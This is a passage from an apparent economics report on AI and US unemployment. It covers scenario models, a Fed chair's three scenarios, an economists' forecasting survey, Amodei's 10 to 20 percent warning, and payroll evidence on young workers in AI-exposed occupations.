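In this model, unemployment rises most when AI costs firms as much as human workers. When AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, firms expand from 250 positions to 312, and many of the new positions go to people. At equal cost, firms expand much less. They dismiss no one and choose the person whenever a human and an AI applicant cost the same, but many openings have no suitable human applicant when firms fill them. AI ends up with 38 percent of the jobs. Unemployment still rises by 8.5 percentage points if each AI system can submit only one application per period, because AI applicants never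 fail the screening by mistake or hold out for better pay.

These numbers depend on three assumptions. The first is the elasticity of demand for the firms' products. At 70 percent of the wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 points when the elasticity is 1.5, by 4.1 points when it is 2, and by 0.7 points when it is 4. If firms cannot add positions, it rises by 23.7 points. The second is that human wages are fixed, so people cannot regain work by accepting lower pay. In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment does not rise when wages are fully flexible. The third is that AI arrives in a single period. Unemployment rises by 8.3 points immediately, and the increase shrinks to 2.9 points by the middle of the run as dismissed workers find new jobs.

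The figures don't measure the size of any national effect. There are too few jobs for the 300 workers from the start, and unemployment after AI arrives is about 32 percent. Fofanah states that the results "put no numbers on real markets". The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, because a forecaster who watches only layoffs would miss all of the damage in the equal-cost case. In both models, a larger saving from AI does not by itself mean more unemployment.

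### The Fed's three scenarios

In November 2026, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh described three scenarios for AI's effects that the Fed's staff had begun to study. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said some other outcome would probably prove more accurate (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He gave no unemployment rates.

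- In the first, workers and owners of capital share the gains. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays close to full employment.
- In the second, growth is also above average, but automation and frictions in the labour market push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).
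- In the third, returns on AI investment disappoint and share prices fall. The economy slows and there is "a more notable rise in unemployment", as quoted by Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*.

Okun's coefficient has a different sign in each scenario. Faster growth comes with roughly unchanged unemployment in the first and higher unemployment in the second. In the third, output weakens and unemployment rises, as Okun's law predicts. A forecaster would have to know which scenario was under way before choosing a coefficient.

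The first two scenarios differ in whether AI complements or displaces workers and in how easily displaced workers move. Korinek and colleagues vary the same factors, but their model has no business cycle and so no counterpart to the third scenario, which Warsh associates with the larger rise in unemployment. His second scenario is evidently much milder than their extreme one, in which automation raises unemployment by 8 points, more than it rose in the 2007–2009 recession.

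### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. The economists included specialists on AI, specialists on technological change and well-known figures such as Nobel laureates.

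Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. In the moderate one, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and run partly autonomous laboratories. In the third, progress is slow. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. Their combined probability for the two scenarios was 61 percent, almost the same as the AI experts' 62 percent.

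Economists then forecast the economy twice, once as they expected it to turn out and once assuming rapid AI progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that their median forecast for 2030 under rapid progress is 3.3 percent growth and 6 percent unemployment, up from 4 percent in 2025. Their median unemployment forecast for 2050 is also 6 percent. So even in a world where AI can do most work better than people, the median economist expects an unemployment rate that the United States has often had in ordinary recessions, and half the rate in the extreme scenario.

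The forecasts for the labour force are much more dramatic. In 2025, 62.6 percent of adults were working or looking for work. With rapid progress, economists expect 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. Combining the two medians for 2030 gives the share of adults with a job:

- in 2025, 62.6 × 0.96 = 60.1 percent
- in 2030 with rapid progress, 59.1 × 0.94 = 55.6 percent

If everyone who left the labour force had kept looking for work, unemployment in 2030 would be (62.6 − 55.6)/62.6, or about 11 percent, close to the 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario. This overstates the similarity, because an ageing population would lower participation anyway. The economists attribute about half of the long-run fall in participation to AI, and counting only half of the 2030 fall gives an unemployment rate of about 9 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement between 6 and 11.9 percent is therefore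 about whether people without work will keep searching, more than about how many people will have jobs.

### Disagreement about effects, more than about AI

Karger and colleagues also split the variance of the survey's forecasts into parts. One part comes from respondents giving different probabilities to rapid, moderate and slow AI progress, and another from their expecting different economic results from the same progress. For GDP growth in 2030, the second part is about 16 percent of the total and some 50 times the first, according to Money and Banking. Most of the remainder is presumably each forecaster's own stated uncertainty. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) puts the variance between scenarios at 5.2 percent, which is higher than Money and Banking's figures imply but still small.

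These shares are for output, or for an outcome the summary does not name, and could be different for unemployment. But the forecasts of labor force participation show the same pattern. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists expect participation in 2050 to be 59.2 percent with slow AI progress, 57.0 with moderate and 55.0 with rapid, a spread of 4.2 points. Within the rapid scenario alone, the 10th to 90th percentile range is 45.5 to 61.0 percent, nearly four times as wide.

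An example shows why the pace of AI matters so little in these forecasts. If an economist expects 6 percent unemployment under rapid progress and 4.5 percent otherwise, a 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives an average forecast of 4.7 percent. Raising that chance to 50 percent raises the forecast only to 5.25 percent. If the chance stays at 14 percent but the economist expects rapid progress to bring 11.9 percent unemployment, as in the extreme scenario, the forecast is 5.5 percent. In this example, expecting capable AI to displace far more people raises the forecast more than expecting rapid progress to be far more likely.

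The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced a good deal since then, so the 14 percent may already be out of date. By the same arithmetic, updating it would change the unemployment forecast by a few tenths of a point. A separate question is whether economists are right to expect so little from such capable AI. Many of them referred to earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Those are poor precedents for the rapid scenario, since an AI that can run a company could presumably also help to install itself. But data centres, power stations and robot factories take years to build, however capable the software is.

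### Amodei's warning

The best-known forecast is older than any of these. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He described a possible future in which the economy grows 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job, which would depart from Okun's law as much as the extreme scenario does.

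Losing half of entry-level cognitive jobs would not necessarily raise unemployment to the 10 to 20 percent given in the warning. Going from 4 to 10 percent would require another 6 percent of the labour force to be out of work. Cognitive occupations employ about 60 percent of the labour force. If a fifth of those jobs are entry-level, losing half of the entry-level jobs would be enough, provided that nobody who lost one found other work. Going from 4 to 20 percent would require another 16 percent of the labour force to be out of work. Entry-level jobs would then have to be more than half of all cognitive jobs, or the losses would have to go well beyond entry level.

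Others in the industry quickly objected, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Amodei repeated his warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The economists in the Karger survey, who answered in the months around that essay, forecast 6 percent unemployment even with rapid AI progress.

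Amodei's company has since given his warning some conditional support. Unemployment reaches the bottom of his range in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and 15.2 percent with the stickiest wages they tried. None of their published runs comes near 20 percent. The model leaves out the fall in spending that mass layoffs could cause, so the upper part of the range can't be ruled out, but nobody has yet published a detailed account of how the economy would get there by 2030.

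### Which of these can be scored?

Few of the figures are forecasts that can be scored, with a stated outcome, date and probability. Others are conditional projections, which state what follows from given assumptions and can be tested only if those assumptions come true.

| Figure | Outcome and date | Probability | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues: growth and participation as respondents expect them | 2030 and 2050 | Yes | Yes |
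| Karger and colleagues: 14% chance of rapid progress | 2030 | Yes | Yes, if judges can agree on what happened |
| Karger and colleagues: 6% unemployment | 2030 and 2050 | Only if progress is rapid | Only if progress is rapid |
| Korinek and colleagues: 3.9, 4.6 and 11.9% | Start of 2030 | None | Only as a test of the model |
| Fofanah: +4.1 to +9.2 points | None | None | No |
| Fed: three scenarios | No figures or dates | None | No |
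| Amodei: 10 to 20% | By May 2030 | "Could" | Only after guessing the probability |

Karger and colleagues' survey is the only one of these designed to be scored against outcomes. Its unemployment forecast is among the parts least likely to be tested, because it applies only if AI progress is rapid, and the economists gave that a 14 percent chance. It will also be hard to judge whether progress has been rapid, because the survey's scenario descriptions combine software, science, the arts and robots, and AI could meet the rapid standard in one while falling far short in another.

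Amodei gave a date for his figure but no probability, so the warning's score depends on how readers interpret "could." If unemployment never reaches 10 percent by May 2030, interpreting "could" as a 10 percent chance gives a Brier score of 0.01, which is excellent. Interpreting it as a 60 percent chance gives 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would get. Unemployment of 4.2 percent in July 2026 rules out only the earliest part of his window.

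Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Researchers can still test the model the way Mui tested the 2022 models, by putting in what happened to AI and comparing the result with actual unemployment. The test would be fair only if they kept the wage assumption at 50 percent, because choosing it afterwards would let them fit any unemployment rate from 3 to 15 percent in a world like the extreme scenario.

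Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. Even in 2030, the unemployment rate would be a poor way to tell the milder scenarios apart. The modest and substantial scenarios differ by 0.7 points of unemployment that year, less than the Fed's typical error of 1.1 points in forecasting the next year's rate. GDP differs by almost 7 percent between the two, and the number of cognitive jobs differs by 3.4 percent, which employment data by occupation could probably detect.

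## What has AI done to employment so far?

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Older workers in exposed occupations fared about as well as those in other occupations. These figures come from the payroll records of one company's clients, and economists disagree about how large the gap is nationally and how much of it AI caused.

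### How researchers measure exposure

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or already does. Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024) used human raters and GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. In the version that many later studies use, a task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is roughly the average of its task scores. For example, an occupation with three tasks that score 1, four that score 0.5 and three that score 0 has an exposure of (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5.

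A high score does not mean that AI will replace anyone, since a task that takes half as long with AI may still need a person. The ratings also date from 2023, when models were much weaker, so researchers use them mainly to rank occupations.

Other measures rely on how people use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks. It separates automation, where the user hands the task over, from complementary use, where the user works on it with the model. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, count a task only if it is rated as something a language model could speed up and people already use Claude for it at work. They give complementary use half the weight of automation. Usage records avoid guesswork about what AI could do, but these records cover only one company's customers. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI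 Do?* (2026) uses survey answers instead, and describes adoption at work as "widespread but shallow".

Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Among the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates are at most 35 percent of the workforce in every occupation. Comparing occupations by exposure therefore partly means comparing office work with manual work, and much of the disagreement about causes comes from this.

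### A 19 percent gap among young workers

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a payroll company. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that were ADP clients continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by the Eloundou ratings and compares young workers in the two most exposed fifths with people of the same age in the other three. Employment stood at 0.89 of its November 2022 level in the exposed group and 1.10 in the comparison group. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.81, so employment in the exposed group is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the comparison group.

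The headline figure in the paper's first version, in August 2025, was 13 percent, and a later update gave 16. Neither is comparable with the 19 percent, because both came from regressions that adjusted for whatever was happening at each firm. By the simpler ratio, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in eleven months, rather than the 6 suggested by comparing 13 with 19. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped the firm-adjusted figure from the headline. It still indicates a decline, but it proved sensitive to improvements in their data processing, and its precision varies from sample to sample.

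In November 2022, the exposed occupations held 57 percent of the jobs of workers aged 22 to 25. This age group then lost 11 percent of those jobs, equal to about 6 percent of its total employment. Growth in other occupations offset most of the loss, so the group's total employment fell 2 percent. Employment rose in every older group, by as much as 11 percent for people aged 35 to 40. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses had little effect on total employment. Across all ages, employment rose 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent overall.

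Base pay hardly differed with exposure to AI, though the records omit bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Slow wage adjustment could explain why base pay differed so little. It also causes most of the unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

### Do other data show the same gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households. The table gives young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, minus their growth in the least exposed fifth.

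| Percentage points | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The survey's overall gap is a sixth of the payroll gap and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the two sources show nearly the same gap in office industries, and the whole discrepancy comes from other industries, chiefly schools, hospitals and government. Part of it comes from the survey weights, which the Census Bureau revised to count more immigrants. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap roughly doubles, to −4.7 points. Jobs may also have moved from ADP's clients, which tend to be large, to firms outside the sample. The payroll study is therefore good evidence of a gap in office work but poor evidence of the gap's size in the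 whole economy.

Government payroll records also show a decline in young workers' employment. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link workers to employers. The records do not give occupations, so Tucker ranked each industry in each state by its exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent, after statistical adjustments, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this rate is hires divided by employment. It returns to normal once employment has fallen by the same percentage as hiring, even if hiring stays low.

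Studies of résumés and job advertisements by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger suggest the same thing, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes similar findings for young workers in Britain.

Researchers who look at broader groups find much smaller effects. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share in the jobs at greatest risk should be falling. The lab's first report, summarised in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. But such a tracker would barely register a change that affects only the youngest workers, since older workers hold most of the jobs in every large occupation.

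Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied recent graduates, the group commentators worried about most. They used the Current Population Survey for June to August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it did not rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Some graduates may have given up looking for work and so not been counted as unemployed. Counting everyone who said they wanted a job raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. The survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise.

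The strongest evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matches survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, collected in late 2023 and 2024, to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time, but their earnings and hours did not change relative to those of other workers. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The data stop in 2024 and mainly cover people who already had jobs, so they cannot rule out an effect on people employers never hired.

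In the United States, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that firms had slowed their hiring of young people.

### Slower hiring, with few extra layoffs

Most researchers agree that workers exposed to AI are not losing their jobs faster. In the ADP records, the share of young workers leaving or losing their jobs fell after 2022 at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, while a gap in hiring opened between the two groups. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary from November, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people there take longer to find new work. In the formula u = s/(s + f), AI exposure goes with a lower job-finding rate f but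 not with a higher separation rate s. One exception is a study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* seems at first to contradict Kaymak. Using the Current Population Survey, the bank's economists found that employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer were moving straight into work from outside the labour force, rather than because of low job-finding rates among the unemployed. The effect on the national unemployment rate was slight.

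But the two studies explain different things. Kaymak's flows don't include graduates who go straight from university into a job without being unemployed first. If employers stop making offers to these graduates, employment falls, but unemployment rises only if the graduates then look for work, and it stays high only if their search is slow. We would expect both findings if employers were making fewer offers.

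Experienced workers have also had a harder time finding jobs. The Richmond Fed sorted people into types by their work history, including a "primary" type who almost always have a job and a "secondary" type who are strongly attached to work but more often unemployed. From November 2022 to September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the primary type and 2 for the secondary type. In earlier downturns, the two rates had moved in parallel.

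Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, then asked how much of the national decline AI could account for. They tracked the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026, weighting each group by its share of the unemployed. The rate fell most among primary workers in exposed occupations, but they are too few of the unemployed to move the average much. Highly exposed workers account for at most a third of the decline. Less exposed workers account for about half, and most of the rest comes from people only loosely attached to the labour force.

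Borovičková and Macaluso measured occupations' exposure to AI with a score that Michael Webb published in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, so they may have misclassified some occupations. A more recent score could raise or lower the share of the decline in job finding attributed to AI. But their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI explains most of the decline, because so much of it is among workers whose jobs have little exposure to AI.

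Experienced workers in exposed jobs can thus keep their jobs at the normal rate and still struggle to find another if they lose one. Payroll counts cannot show this, but data on long job searches can. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that 1.1 percent of the labour force had been searching for six months or more in September 2026, a rate that had barely changed in a year. But the long-term unemployed have made up a growing share of all the unemployed since early 2023, which had previously happened only after recessions. The increase was largest for unemployed mid-career graduates, 29 percent of whom had been searching that long, up from 22 percent in 2018 and 2019. These figures are not evidence that AI caused the longer searches.

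### What else could have caused the gap

Critics of the AI explanation argue that hiring began to fall too early for AI to be the cause. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. David Deming, a Harvard economist, told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release, so "it's something else". In the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two Google economists, call the AI diagnosis "flawed" and argue that firms lacked usable AI tools when hiring fell. Google sells AI and has an interest in AI not being blamed, but that doesn't weaken the argument about dates.

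Tucker's results offer evidence both for and against an AI effect on hiring. Hiring of young workers in the most exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and firms became less likely to replace young workers who left, compared with older workers in the same industries. A sharp break at that date suggests an AI effect, but few employers could have reorganised junior work around a new chatbot within a quarter. Some may have held off hiring because they expected to need fewer people, but Tucker also finds that some trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

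Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations by adding controls to a regression across about 600 occupations. Each number below is the change in young workers' employment from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, after controlling for the factor named. The columns differ in how long a firm had to be in the ADP records to be included.

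| Percentage points | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for interest rates makes almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The test is limited, though, because its sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture industries that produce goods. They could miss a software firm that stopped hiring when raising money from investors became expensive. Tucker instead estimated how each industry responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and concluded that these changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through the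 middle of 2025. Applied to Tucker's 12 percent estimate, that is at most 3 percentage points. Higher rates also explain the start of the decline better than its continuation, since the payroll gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. If this over-hiring explained the gap, leaving out technology firms or computer occupations should shrink it, but the gap hardly changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by the end of 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards.

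That is the best evidence against over-hiring as a full explanation, but on rounded figures the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT was released. Relative employment fell by about 13 points in the roughly 29 months before the release, or 0.45 points a month, and by about 17 points in the 43 months after it, or 0.4 points a month. The decline did last longer than a return to normal would have. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because in 2020 the pandemic had closed many of the restaurants and shops whose workers are in the comparison group.

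Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate of AI's effect by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other, where it is no longer statistically significant. The smaller estimates are better if graduates are struggling because the pandemic damaged their education, or because employers want fewer of them for some reason other than AI. But language models are good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If AI is why employers want fewer new graduates, the control removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

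Splitting the sample by the share of workers with degrees partly separates AI's effect from other problems facing graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and shrank in the most exposed. Trouble specific to graduates cannot explain this pattern, which extends to workers aged up to 30. In occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, young workers' employment fell regardless of exposure, which suggests that something besides AI is also hurting graduates.

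**Remote work.** Some economists think that firms with remote teams are reluctant to hire beginners, who need people around them to learn from. Remote jobs also tend to be more exposed to AI, so remote work could explain part of the gap. Controlling for it in the table removes little of the gap. The table uses the remote-work measure from Lambert and Schindler (2026), who found a much weaker link between AI exposure and employment once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result when they followed the same procedure with ADP data. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in the summer of 2026 was related to remote work.

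The best evidence that AI caused the job losses comes from the Claude records. If it did, jobs should disappear where people hand tasks over to AI and not where they work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered automation, complementary use and total use in one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point after 40. Complementary use had no significant effect on young workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for those over 40. Interest rates, remote work and bad schooling would not obviously produce this pattern.

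Young people might still suffer most simply because they depend on being hired, while people who already have jobs are barely affected when employers stop recruiting. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the St. Louis Fed describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, and according to Higher Ed Dive they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) also attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to weak hiring. It finds no large AI job losses in high-tech industries, which employ only about one graduate in ten. However, a general hiring slump does not explain why automation in particular predicts the losses, or why the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds, who start exposed and unexposed jobs at more similar rates.

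None of these tests is a randomized comparison of firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not call their results causal. The payroll data suggest that AI's effect on young workers in exposed occupations up to mid-2026 was roughly 5 to 19 points, though the low estimate is uncertain enough that the effect could be zero. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in office work, but other factors have too, and the data don't yet show how much of the decline is due to AI.

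### The labour market in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.4 percent in February. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Unemployment can be this low without job growth because the labour force is hardly growing.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune, in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, that employers hired 5.4 million people in September, or 3.4 percent of payrolls, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1 percent. The four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Wages were growing by about 3.5 percent a year. This pattern of few layoffs and weak hiring began in 2023, and the soft landing depended on it.

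In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review published in November, Fed staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) call AI's effects on the labour market so far "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. AI use is growing quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the August revision of the payroll study raised its estimated gap from 15 to 19 percent, but that change would hardly affect a judgement about the whole economy.

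The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives a total of 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, which is equal to 0.3 percent of September's layoffs. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above their earlier trend, so AI may so far have created more construction jobs than the number of layoffs companies attribute to it, though for different people. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

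The count of job cuts attributed to AI depends on what employers choose to say. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it may not mention AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also omits jobs that firms decided not to fill, which is where most of the studies find the effect. A low count is therefore consistent with either side of the dispute about young workers.

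In their outlook for 2027, published in November, Goldman's economists expect the low-hire, low-fire market to last another year before AI displacement has a larger impact. They forecast growth of 2.4 percent in 2027 and no recession. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimated in October that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers. That is between Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030, but Briggs's figure covers the whole transition, however long it takes.

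Earlier waves of automation suggest that AI's effect on employment could be delayed until a recession. Routine occupations, from machine operation to secretarial and clerical work, employ a smaller share of Americans than they once did, but the decline was not steady. It happened in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and the share did not recover afterwards. Briggs finds that automation does limited damage to employment while the economy is healthy and much more in a slowdown. Employers presumably put off disruptive changes while business is good and make them when they have to cut costs anyway. If so, the next recession could raise unemployment by more than the fall in output implies, as happened in 2009.

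Sceptics think a wave of layoffs is simply not coming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Narayanan expects the core of many jobs to shrink while the checking and supervision around it grows. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. That would slow displacement, but it would also leave firms with people they could do without in a recession, so it fits Goldman's account as well as his own. Both sides expect few layoffs in 2027, so next year's figures will be little help in deciding between them unless there is a recession.

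## Can estimates of AI exposure be turned into a forecast of unemployment?

Economists cannot forecast unemployment from exposure estimates alone, because the estimates only compare occupations with one another. The 19 percent gap between exposed and less exposed young workers could mean almost a percentage point of extra unemployment or hardly any, depending on what the missing workers are doing instead.

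### Why a gap between occupations is not a national effect

Suppose an economy has 200 workers, half of them in occupations exposed to AI, and AI eliminates 10 of the exposed jobs. The table shows what a researcher comparing exposed and unexposed workers would find in three cases.

| What else happens | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Measured gap | People out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 workers stay unemployed | 90 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
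| All 10 move to other occupations | 90 | 110 | 18% | 0 |
| The 10 stay unemployed, and a slump cuts every occupation by a further 5% | 85.5 | 95 | 10% | 19.5 |

The employment gap between the exposed and comparison groups is largest when nobody is out of work, because each worker who moves lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. In the slump, unemployment nearly doubles but the gap stays at 10 percent, because the comparison cancels whatever affects both groups equally. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

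AI probably has several effects that reach many occupations at once. Data-centre construction and higher share prices add to spending on many sorts of work, and lost wages would reduce it. A comparison of occupations can therefore miss jobs AI has created as easily as jobs it has destroyed.

Another problem is that comparing unemployment rates by occupation can hide the effect of AI. The Current Population Survey lists unemployed people under their last job, as the Dallas Fed points out. If a computer science graduate who used to work in a café cannot find a first programming job, the survey counts this person as an unemployed café worker, which raises unemployment in the comparison group.

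Comparing places instead of occupations does not solve the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This makes it more likely that AI contributed to the decline, but the measure is still relative, and young people can also move between states.

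### How much unemployment could the 19 percent gap imply?

The gap limits how much unemployment this one group could account for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14.3 million employed people aged 20 to 24 in 2025 and 36.3 million aged 25 to 34. Assuming workers are spread evenly within each band, about 12.2 million were aged 22 to 25.

If 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, as in the payroll study, that was about 7 million people. If this group had grown by 10 percent, as the less exposed group did, it would have reached 7.7 million. Employment 19 percent below that level would be a shortfall of about 1.5 million workers. If all of them were unemployed, they would add 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate in a labour force of 170 million.

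National unemployment rose by only 0.6 points between late 2022 and July 2026, so the gap could in principle explain the whole increase. But 0.9 points is an extreme case, and more realistic assumptions lower it:

- The payroll sample has too many exposed jobs. In the national survey, the Dallas Fed finds only 16.4 percent of young people's employment in the most exposed third of occupations. That group is narrower than two-fifths of occupations, but using 16.4 percent in place of 57 lowers the limit to about 0.25 points.
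- Many of the missing workers have other jobs. In the payroll data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 percent, which nationally would be about 230,000 people, or 0.14 points.

The second figure may be too low. Firms in the payroll sample increased total employment by 6.3 percent over the period, while US payrolls grew by 3.1 percent. If employment of young workers at these firms also did about 3 points better than the national average, it fell by 5 percent nationally, and the rise in unemployment would be nearly 0.4 points.

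The Dallas Fed made its own estimate from the national survey. The share of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 0.9 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025, and people aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labour force. Multiplying the two gives a rise in the unemployment rate of at most 0.1 percentage points.

All these figures measure only the youngest workers' losses relative to their peers, so they cannot be used to limit estimates of how AI may have affected older workers or hiring in every occupation at once.

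### What the studies that found nothing rule out

A study may find no clear employment gap (a null result) either because AI has eliminated few jobs or because the data are too noisy to reveal the losses. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tests the null results against an extreme case, full conversion, in which employers turn all the time that AI saves into lower employment.

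Their calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the time saved. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent. Each hour of use therefore saved about a third of an hour, or 0.36 hours on the dates that match their first employment comparison. Under full conversion, an occupation that does 10 percent of its work with AI would lose 3.6 percent of its jobs.
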